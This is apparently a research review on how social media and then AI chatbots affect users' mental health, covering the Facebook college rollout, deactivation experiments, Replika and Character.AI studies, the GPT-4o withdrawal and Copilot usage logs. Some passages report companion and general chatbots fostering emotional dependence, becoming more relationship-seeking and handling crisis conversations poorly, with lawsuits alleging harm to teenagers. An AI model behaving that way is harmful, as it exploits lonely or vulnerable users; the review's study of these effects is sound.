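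Braghieri and colleagues used characteristics such as age, sex and race to predict each student's risk of mental illness, and found that after Facebook arrived, symptoms tended to worsen most among those at highest risk. The effect was also larger for students who lived off campus or had credit card debt. One explanation is that Facebook made it easier for students to compare themselves with people who seemed happier. Students also raised their estimates of how much alcohol their classmates drank after Facebook arrived, although reported drinking changed much less.

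### Doubts about the comparison

Facebook opened first at Harvard and other elite universities, and reached many community colleges last. Eckles points out in *thefacebook and mental health trends* that students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health than those in the last group, by about as much as Facebook's estimated effect. The gap between them might therefore have widened even without Facebook.

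The result depends heavily on these two groups. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 standard deviations and is no longer statistically significant. Dropping the last group also makes it insignificant. The researchers replied that excluding the first group could understate the effect, because its students were at higher risk and had used Facebook the longest. Eckles, who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, answered that students at higher risk are also less likely to have followed the same trend as everyone else.

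Another of the study's comparisons does not require Harvard to resemble a community college. It compares students at the same college at the same time who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time. In early 2006, for example, a Harvard senior had had access for more than three semesters and a first-year student for only one. This comparison also suggests that longer exposure did harm. Seniors differ from first-years in other ways too, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

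Even if the estimate is right, it applies to an early Facebook that had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of other people's posts. Ranked feeds, video and smartphone use all came later. Braghieri and colleagues argue that social media still consists largely of people presenting flattering versions of their lives, and that the later features may have made the harm worse. They also concede that comparisons may hurt less when a feed is full of strangers. The rollout can't show whether these changes increased or reduced the harm overall. The US Surgeon General's advisory on social media and young people's mental health nevertheless cited the study, extending a result about college students to children.

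### What was visible at the time

Most of the evidence for the rollout study existed by 2006. Colleges had been running the health survey since before Facebook existed, and Facebook had published the names of the colleges it admitted. But the survey had no questions about social media, and nobody combined the two sets of records until much later. Braghieri and colleagues found articles in college newspapers from the period that hinted at harm to mental health. Their study appeared in 2022, when more than half of the world's population already had a social media account.

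In 2007 Nicole Ellison, Charles Steinfield and Cliff Lampe published a survey of 286 undergraduates at Michigan State University. Students who used Facebook more intensively had more useful social ties, and the benefits seemed greatest for those with low self-esteem or low satisfaction with life. Yet the rollout study later found the most harm among vulnerable students. Both results could be true, because a student may gain acquaintances and still feel worse, but a government relying on the 2007 survey of early users would have seen little cause for concern.

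An analyst with the right data in 2007 might still have missed the harm. The economist Scott Cunningham, whom Eckles quotes, noted that the statistical method then in common use shows no clear effect when applied semester by semester. Newer methods do show one. The older method also detects harm when it averages all the semesters after Facebook's arrival, so the analyst could have found it, but the finding would have been easier to dispute.

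### Paying people to leave

Once nearly everyone has access to a service, researchers can still study its effects by paying some people to stop using it. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and compared them with users who kept theirs. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) gives the results for a main sample of 1,661 people. Those who left reported better well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

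Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of five additional weeks.

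Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, though the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they tested. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The average psychological treatment improves well-being by 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15%.

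Heavy users did not respond significantly more than light users when Allcott and colleagues split each sample at the median level of use. The researchers had expected that people who gave up more hours might benefit more. Perhaps the first few minutes a day do much of the harm, or perhaps people who use a platform heavily get more out of each hour. The comparison is also weak evidence about the most compulsive users, who make up only a small part of the heavier half. Anyone unwilling to leave for $25 a week could not take part, and fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment.

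Age and sex seemed to matter more than hours of use. Instagram's effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, and less than half that in every other group. Facebook's effect was larger among people over 35. These comparisons were not part of the original plan, so they need confirmation. If they are right, the group Facebook affects most has changed since 2004, and researchers who kept studying only college students on Facebook would have missed the change.

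Both trials may understate the harm from social media as a whole. Tracking software showed that people who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps, and people who left Facebook moved about three-quarters of it. If TikTok makes people as unhappy as Instagram does, replacing one with the other won't change how happy they are.

Participants' friends also stayed online. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would want to leave TikTok or Instagram. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok by themselves, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college leave, themselves included. A person can therefore feel worse off without an app and still wish that nobody had it. Deactivation experiments, including those on AI assistants, cannot detect this kind of harm when they remove one person at a time.

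### The dispute over teenagers

The participants in the 2020 experiment were all at least 18, but the fiercest argument about social media concerns younger people. The psychologist Jean Twenge argued in *iGen* (2017) that smartphones and social media were a main cause of the rise in depression among American teenagers since about 2012. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a broader version of this argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Part of their evidence is the gap between heavy and light users. Twenge and Keith Campbell (2019) analysed three surveys of 221,096 adolescents in the US and Britain. Those who used digital media for at least five hours a day were 48% to 171% more likely to be unhappy, have low well-being or show risk factors for suicide than those who used it for under an hour.

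Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), psychologists then both at Oxford, analyzed surveys of 355,358 adolescents, including some of the same surveys, and reached a very different conclusion. They found that digital technology use was negatively associated with well-being but explained at most 0.4% of the variation in it, and that regularly eating potatoes had almost as strong a negative association.

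Much of the disagreement between these findings is about how to express the same small correlation. Suppose that one teenager in ten is a heavy user, and that 8% of heavy users are severely depressed, compared with 4% of everyone else. Twenge might say that heavy use doubles the risk. Orben and Przybylski might say that it explains only about 0.3% of the variation in who is depressed, because most heavy users are not depressed and most depressed teenagers are not heavy users. Even if heavy use caused the whole gap, ending heavy use would prevent only about one case in eleven, though that could still be a great many people.

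Neither way of expressing the correlation shows what caused it. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book that young people who already have mental health problems tend to use social media more, or differently. Adjusting for known differences may not remove this selection effect. When Allcott and colleagues applied ordinary non-experimental methods to their own participants, the estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions.

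Studies that follow the same children over time suggest that both sides are partly right. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) used repeated surveys of 17,409 young people in Britain and found that girls who used social media more at ages 11 to 13 were less satisfied with life a year later, as were boys who used it more at 14 and 15. The link appeared again at around 19, but not at most other ages. Falling satisfaction also predicted greater use later. Because the link varied with age, an average across all teenagers could hide harm concentrated in a few years. Many of Facebook's college users were around 19, but they were too old to reveal any harm at ages 11 to 15.

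Haidt also argues that a teenager whose friends have all moved online loses out whether or not they join them. This is harder to test because, if it is true, comparing heavy and light users in the same school would miss much of the damage. Gerbner's team had made the same point about comparing heavy and light television viewers. The college rollout is some of the best evidence that effects on whole communities can be measured, but smartphones reached teenagers almost everywhere within a few years and did not spread from place to place in such a clear sequence.

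### Meta's own surveys

Facebook's researchers had better records of heavy use than anyone outside the company. In 2019 three of them, Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Goetz Davis, published a survey of 20,000 American users, matched to the company's logs. They classified use as problematic if people reported both a serious effect on their sleep, work or relationships and a lack of control over their use. At most 3.1% of users met this definition. These users spent more time on Facebook than others, particularly at night.

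Unpublished surveys gave a much higher figure. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of the company's internal documents to American regulators and *The Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper reported that one in eight users surveyed by the company described compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. That would be about 360 million people across all of Facebook. The newspaper also reported that the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had closed its user well-being team in late 2019.

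The gap between 3.1% and 12.5% probably reflects different definitions, as with the varying estimates of gaming disorder. Both figures also rely on users to judge how Facebook has affected them. The most famous of the leaked slides has the same limitation. In it, 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Meta pointed out that on the 11 other problems in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

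Lawsuits have made more documents public. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had worked with the ratings company Nielsen on its own deactivation study, called Project Mercury. According to a court filing by school districts suing the company, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed. The reported result agrees with *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, so it added little to what scientists knew about the effect and mattered more as evidence of what the company knew.

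### Courts and age limits

The first verdict came in March 2026, 22 years after Facebook opened. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their products had harmed her, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported Meta's appeal the following month.

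In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory, and promised to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection when Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled with both plaintiffs (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Thousands of other cases are pending.

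The verdict is evidence about one person's life, not about social media's average effects. The settlements are weaker evidence, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. The cases may still change the products more than two decades of research did.

Some governments have tried to keep children off the platforms. On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a University of Newcastle survey of 408 adolescents, conducted before the ban and three months after it started. More than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, many through their own accounts. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds.

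The country's internet regulator, eSafety, found much the same. The share of children with an account fell from 52% to 42%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). But the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that most children aged 10 to 15 used social media as often as before, and that their parents knew less about it. The regulator blamed the companies for poor age checks. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, which suggests that they did not turn to chatbots instead.

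These evaluations mainly show whether children obeyed the ban, and it is too early to know whether it improves their mental health. Because use has changed so little, any improvement in the first few months would be hard to detect, and finding none would not show that social media is harmless. The Australian government has defended the policy by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, which works even though some teenagers break it (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)). Britain, France, Spain and several other countries have moved towards similar laws. If they start on different dates and enforce the laws properly, researchers will be able to study the effects of removing social media much as they studied the effects of Facebook's arrival at different colleges.

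### The college users as a forecast

Facebook's effect on its first users correctly indicated the direction of social media's later effects, but only when researchers measured whole campuses. The rollout study and the later experiments all found that the platforms made people feel slightly worse on average. A forecast based on the 2007 survey of heavy and light users at Michigan State would have been more optimistic.

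The effect was also surprisingly similar in size 16 years later. The rollout estimate was 0.085 standard deviations, and Allcott and colleagues found 0.060 and 0.041 among adults. Some of this similarity must be luck, because the people, the product and the method were all different. Braghieri and colleagues extrapolate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019, but only by assuming, among other things, that its effects never changed.

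The early users were a poor guide to the kinds of harm that followed. Facebook's arrival had almost no effect on eating disorders among students, yet body image became a central complaint about Instagram, and one of the plaintiffs who settled in October 2026 blamed Meta for disordered eating. The plaintiffs in that trial said they had started on YouTube as early as age 3 and on the other platforms at around 9. Studies of undergraduates on a closed network of classmates could not have shown how social media affects nine-year-olds, or how children would fare among strangers. In 2021 an internal Instagram survey, later made public by the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, found that about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had received an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week.

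Social media also affected people who may never have used it. Braghieri and colleagues cite studies of the spread of Twitter and the Russian network VK that found social media increased hate crimes, and research on VK and Facebook that found it increased protests. These effects depend on millions of people using a network for politics, so they were hard to foresee when Facebook was a site for students to look one another up.

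The evidence came too late to serve as an early warning, even though the records existed. By the end of 2005 most American colleges had Facebook, and the health survey had questioned students before and after it arrived. Adding a question about social media and linking the answers to Facebook's published list of colleges could have produced a tentative warning by about 2007, when the site had tens of millions of users and Instagram did not yet exist.

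## Companion apps: early attachment to chatbots, 2017 to 2026

Companion apps are chatbots designed for friendship, romance or role-play. Researchers were much quicker to study them than they had been to study Facebook. By 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, they were publishing studies of people who used Replika, the best-known American app. These studies showed a small group growing attached to chatbots before most people had talked to one.

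### What the apps offered, and to whom

Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014 as a chatty companion with the personality of a young woman. Replika followed in 2017 and gave each user one companion to name, dress and confide in. Subscribers could make it a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Character.AI opened to the public in 2022 and became popular with teenagers. It let people talk to characters that other users had created, many based on celebrities or fictional characters.

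The companies' user numbers are hard to compare. De Freitas and colleagues give 660 million users for Xiaoice, 28 million active users for Character.AI and 2.5 million for Replika. Yet *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* puts the registered users of all companion apps in 2025 at "more than 100 million". Xiaoice's total presumably includes many people who tried it once.

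Typical Replika users wanted to be more social but had few friends offline. Many lived in small towns, had a lot of spare time, or were going through something hard, such as a death in the family. Some were bullied teenagers. From the start, then, the app probably attracted the people who stood to benefit most from it (selection on gains), since a chatbot that comforts someone in this position may do little for a person with plenty of friends.

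### The students who credited Replika with saving their lives

In late 2021, Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, 2024). On a standard scale, 90% of the students counted as lonely, compared with 53% in earlier studies of American students, but 90% also felt they had medium or high social support. About three times as many students said Replika encouraged contact with other people as said it displaced such contact, though most mentioned neither effect.

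Thirty of the students, or 3%, wrote unprompted that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. This figure cannot be generalized to all Replika users, still less to the public. The researchers emailed a random selection of users, but the results cover only students who had kept the app for over a month and chose to answer. Anyone whom Replika upset in the first week had probably left, and anyone who had died could not reply. Maples and colleagues themselves warn of selection bias. Applying the 3% to the roughly 30 million users Replika had by 2024 would give an implausible 900,000 prevented suicide attempts. The figure could also be too low for the students themselves, because the survey did not ask all of them whether Replika had had this effect. Nobody can know what the thirty would have done without the app.

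The thirty accounts do show that people in crisis were confiding in chatbots by 2021, so developers had reason to prepare for such conversations. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites the 3% alongside a later test of 29 commercially available chatbots, none of which responded adequately to a crisis.

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a study of Replika's Reddit forum with darker findings than the survey's. Laestadius and colleagues studied 582 posts from 2017 to 2021 and found patterns of emotional dependence like those in unhealthy human relationships. Forum posters are no more typical of Replika users than survey respondents are, so both studies could be right about the people they covered.

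### Does a companion make people lonelier?

Later studies followed people over time. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* compared what 1,984 Replika users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The researchers matched these users with thousands of people who had written similar things beforehand but went on to post about ChatGPT and its rivals, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither.

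Signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts increased in the Replika users' posts relative to all three comparison groups. Much of the loneliness gap appears to come from the comparison groups, whose posts became less lonely while Replika users' posts hardly changed. The method accounts for fixed differences between people, but not for a breakup or bereavement that led someone to download the app. People who discuss a Replika also have more reason to mention loneliness, whether or not they feel worse. The researchers identified users from posts written after the start of 2023, so some may have joined the forums because of an upheaval at Replika that February.

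Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months, which let them examine whether loneliness came before chatbot use or after it. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for company or personal advice four months later, and people who used chatbots more in this way felt more isolated four months later. If both links are causal, lonely people could turn to chatbots and become lonelier, which could lead them to use chatbots even more.

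The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is firmer than the evidence for the reverse. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected. They call their analysis exploratory. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and that participants' average use of chatbots for social purposes did not change significantly during the year. The stable average counts against the idea that ordinary users move steadily towards heavy use.

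The best experiment is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the inner workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, professed feelings and expressed interest in the user's life. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

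In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Over the same period, participants became sadder when conversations ended, and this happened faster with the warm versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with dependence. Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also reports no significant effect of the type of conversation in a four-week trial.

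The moderately warm version of the chatbot produced the most attachment, while the warmest one put people off. This comparison varied the chatbot's warmth, not the time people spent with it. To study exposure, Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who had only one conversation. At the end of the month, people who had talked to the AI every weekday were about twice as likely as this group to take up an offer to say goodbye to it. People were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or twenty, so this comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial. And since nobody talked for more than about ten minutes a day, the trial is weak evidence about people who talk for hours.

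Other results are mixed. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. But South Korean students who used a social chatbot several times a week for four weeks reported 15% less loneliness, according to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users*. The effect may depend on what the chatbot replaces, as it did with television. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a study by Li, Folk and colleagues in which messaging a randomly chosen stranger reduced loneliness more than talking to a supportive chatbot. A chatbot could therefore help someone who would otherwise talk to nobody and still be a bad substitute for other people.

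### Attachment, addiction or neither

People who call a chatbot their best friend may mean different things. In psychology, an attachment has four parts: wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, drawing confidence from them to explore the world, and suffering when separated. In 2026, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none had shown an attachment in this sense, or a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the reviewers saw a wide range of involvement instead of a single path from fondness to disorder.

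The review shows how little researchers have proved about addiction, but it does not rule addiction out. It covered few studies, and the records of its original search had been lost. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that another team concluded that users' own descriptions match the criteria for behavioural addiction, and that the most common form was immersion in role-play. Some of those users had tried to quit and failed, which is better evidence of a problem than long hours or frequent thoughts about a character.

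Nobody can yet say how common such problems are. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that researchers write their own questionnaires or adapt ones about social media, smartphones or the internet. It also found that some of these may count reliance on a useful tool as emotional dependence. For example, a programmer who feels lost when a chatbot goes down could score highly without being emotionally attached to it.

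### From Replika's change to the loss of GPT-4o

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Luka, the app's developer, responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote that they felt rejected and heartbroken, and the moderators of their Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough*, the share of forum posts mentioning mental health rose from 0.13% before the change to 0.65% after it, which is still only about one post in 150.

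In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many people liked for its warmth, with GPT-5, which they found colder. The two events allow an unusually direct test of whether the behaviour of early companion users predicted that of a wider public. Julian De Freitas, who led the earlier Replika research, and his colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The table combines their results, as reported in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), with each product's approximate size and each company's response.

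| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2.5 million active | about 700 million a week |
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |
| Return of the old version | after seven weeks, for people who had joined before February | within days, for paying subscribers |

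Replika users' reactions predicted the kind of reaction ChatGPT users would have. In both forums, people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Negative posts rose half as much for ChatGPT as for Replika, and some of that rise must have come from people who found GPT-5 less useful. De Freitas suspects that Reddit users react more strongly than the average person, but expects that the average person would react too.

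OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. By then only subscribers could select it, so the figure leaves out free users who missed it, but strong loyalty to GPT-4o was evidently rare.

Companion app users do not always grieve when the app changes. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) analysed 210,840 reviews of Character.AI and matched each to the version of the app then in use. The negative reviews were mostly about content filters, login failures, advertisements and characters that forgot things, and they expressed fairly little sadness or anger. App stores attract different kinds of comments from forums, but the contrast with Replika may also be partly because Character.AI offers many characters, while a Replika user has one.

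### Companionship in general assistants and among teenagers

Many people now seek companionship from general-purpose chatbots as well as from companion apps. In a 2026 poll that Boles cites, 27% of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection. Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of their British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, although only 4% did so daily. Of those who had, 68% used a general assistant such as ChatGPT and 5% used a companion app. Heavy users of AI were 11 times more likely than others to have sought this kind of conversation.

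These surveys group asking for advice about a quarrel with having an AI partner. Romance alone is less common, but The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that one in five Americans has tried an AI made to simulate a romantic partner. Personal conversation is a small part of the use of general assistants. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

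General assistants have become more like companions. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was slightly less relationship-seeking than the version that had produced the most attachment in their trial.

The definition of a companion matters even more for teenagers. The charity Common Sense Media reported in 2025 that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and that 52% used one at least a few times a month. A Pew survey later that year found that only 9% used Character.AI, compared with 59% who used ChatGPT, so many of the teenagers in the first survey were probably thinking of general assistants or of characters built into social media apps. About a third of the teenagers in the first survey said they had used companions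 for social interaction or relationships, which is a better measure of how common AI companionship has become.

The specialist apps have struggled more. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, as Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports. The winning bidder at auction offered $24.7 million for the business and its 21 million accounts, or a little over a dollar per account, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A new owner may soon change the characters these users talk to.

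### The deaths that led to lawsuits

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots and that the company had released a product it knew was dangerous for children. Other families made similar claims, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

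These boys had talked with chatbots at length before they died, but the claim that the chatbots caused their deaths is an allegation, which the companies have disputed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases, including the one in Florida, so no jury decided the question in those cases. By then, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

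The cases cannot show how often chatbots contribute to a suicide. Suicide is one of the leading causes of death among young people, and most American teenagers now use chatbots, so some of those who die by suicide will have used one even if chatbots have no effect. Researchers would need to compare suicide rates among teenagers who use chatbots and similar teenagers who don't, and to count any deaths that chatbots prevent.

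### How well Replika's users predicted what followed

Early surveys of Replika users probably made the app's effect on loneliness look too positive. Students surveyed in 2021 mostly described support, but stronger studies since then have tended to find either no lasting benefit or slightly more loneliness. Forum posts about dependence were a better guide, although the people who wrote them were no more representative than the survey respondents.

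Most ordinary ChatGPT users did not become as attached to the chatbot as Replika users did to theirs. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a survey of 496 American adults, 45% said chatbots had not changed how lonely they felt, 10% said they felt less lonely and 5% said they felt lonelier. But if one in a thousand ChatGPT users had reacted severely in August 2025, that would have been about 700,000 people, equal to more than a quarter of the number of active Replika users.

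The early research correctly identified grief and dependence as risks, but mostly in adults who had sought a companion. It gave little warning about people who became attached to a product they had opened for help with work, or about children in crisis. Italy's regulator warned of danger to minors a year before the Florida boy's death, but it was worried about sexual content.

Evidence that withdrawing a chatbot could distress users was available well before OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025. Replika users' distress was public in February 2023, and by the end of 2024 De Freitas and colleagues had published their evidence and tested whether letting people return to the old version would help. OpenAI still removed GPT-4o without offering that option, then restored it within days. The evidence on loneliness came later, with Folk and Dunn's panel in 2026, when about a quarter of Americans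 were already talking to chatbots about their personal lives.

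## General AI assistants: what heavy users have shown so far, 2023 to 2026

Replika's users wanted a companion, whereas most people open ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot to look something up, write something or finish a piece of work. Companion apps may therefore be a poor guide to how heavy use of these general assistants affects people. Direct evidence is still thin because ChatGPT is only four years old. It consists of usage records, some surveys and a handful of experiments, and nobody yet knows how these assistants will affect most users in the long run.

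### Heavy users were different from the start

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used records from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, to study whether people change as they gain experience. They followed 11,905 people between April and September 2024, excluding anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of the year. They picked about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 with 50 or more. An ordinary random sample would have contained few heavy users, since most people try Copilot a handful of times and stop.

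People active on Copilot on at least 26 days held more conversations a day, sent more messages in each and wrote longer sentences than those active on ten days or fewer. About 8.9% of the more active group's conversations were about programming, compared with 5.1% for the least active group, and 1.2% were about travel, compared with 3.2%.

Most of the differences between light and heavy Copilot users were there from the beginning, so practice doesn't explain them. As people used Copilot over time, their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and the share of tasks they completed rose by 2% at most. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes. People also tried 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task over time, which suggests that they found a few uses they liked and kept to them.

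Copilot's average user nevertheless changed a good deal in six months. Simple factual look-ups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to write something rose from 6% to 12%. Both shifts moved the average towards the more complex work that heavy users did more of. This happened mainly because people who joined later used Copilot differently from earlier users. Hicke and Tomlinson checked this by looking only at people who used Copilot on one to four days, and so had little time to learn. The later these people started, the more closely they fitted the new pattern.

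The figures for completed tasks are the least reliable part of the study. A language model judged whether each task was complete, and when two people judged a sample, they agreed with each other only 62% of the time. The study also covers one product in 2024, before most people had access to AI agents. Newcomers may have differed because Copilot had improved, or because Microsoft had begun to reach other kinds of people.

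### What sticky habits do to the two forecasts

The adopter forecast, that later users will respond as earlier ones did, was inaccurate for Copilot. A prediction based on the typical user in April would have been wrong about the typical newcomer in September.

The intensity forecast, that ordinary users will come to behave like heavy ones, appeared to do better, since the average did move that way. But few individual users changed in this way. The average moved because new people were arriving with different habits, and totals alone can't distinguish this from experience turning casual users into heavy ones. If heavy use does harm, the difference affects who is at risk. If experience makes people heavy users, casual users are gradually becoming at risk. If new arrivals explain the change, the risk is to people who use AI intensively from their first week.

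Either forecast could still prove correct, however. Hicke and Tomlinson sorted people by the total number of days on which they used Copilot, so a person who went from weekly use in April to daily use in September would simply count as highly active. The study is better evidence about what people do with a chatbot than about how often they open it. It is compatible with OpenAI's finding that new ChatGPT users send more messages after six months, because people can ask more questions without asking different kinds of questions.

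The same study explains why WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, contains so many heavy users. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a website used mainly by AI developers, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Anyone who found the offer was probably already an enthusiast. Even among WildChat's least active users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% were creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among Copilot's least active users. Some "users" were software sending thousands of near-identical requests. WildChat also has no accounts, so researchers identify people by internet address, and one heavy user who moves between home and office can look like two lighter ones. Many studies of how people use chatbots rely on this collection, so their results may describe enthusiasts rather than the public.

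### Early adopters in 227 countries and territories

The typical early user also differs by country. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sampled up to 250 Copilot users from each of 227 countries and territories over the same six months of 2024, and used a language model to sort the conversations of these 54,841 people by purpose. Schooling was the most common main use in about two-thirds of the countries. The share of people who used Copilot mainly for schooling was larger in poorer countries, while leisure was more common in richer ones.

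Daepp and Slaughter suggest that students may be the first to adopt chatbots everywhere, and that poorer countries are at an earlier stage. If so, schooling will make up a smaller share of use in those countries as other people join, and current users are a poor guide to who will use chatbots later. But people in poorer countries may need more help with schooling, in which case the pattern could last. Or professionals in rich countries may have already moved their work to paid chatbots. A snapshot of one free product is not enough to distinguish these explanations. It also excludes anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it doesn't cover people who tried Copilot and gave up.

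Language also made early users less typical. People in Asia and Africa wrote to Copilot in English far more often than expected from the number of English speakers there, and African languages were almost absent. AI models handled many of these languages badly at the time, so the first users there were probably better educated than their neighbours. People who join once a chatbot works well in their own language may use it for other things.

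Conclusions about early adopters can also depend on which product is studied. Anthropic (2025), which makes Claude, found that countries with low use of Claude per person concentrated on coding, which accounted for more than half of all use in India and about a third worldwide. A researcher might conclude from Claude's records that early adopters in poorer countries are programmers, but from Copilot's that they are schoolchildren and students.

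### The first large warning

None of these records show whether heavy use is good or bad for people. The first large attempt to find out came in March 2025, when OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both.

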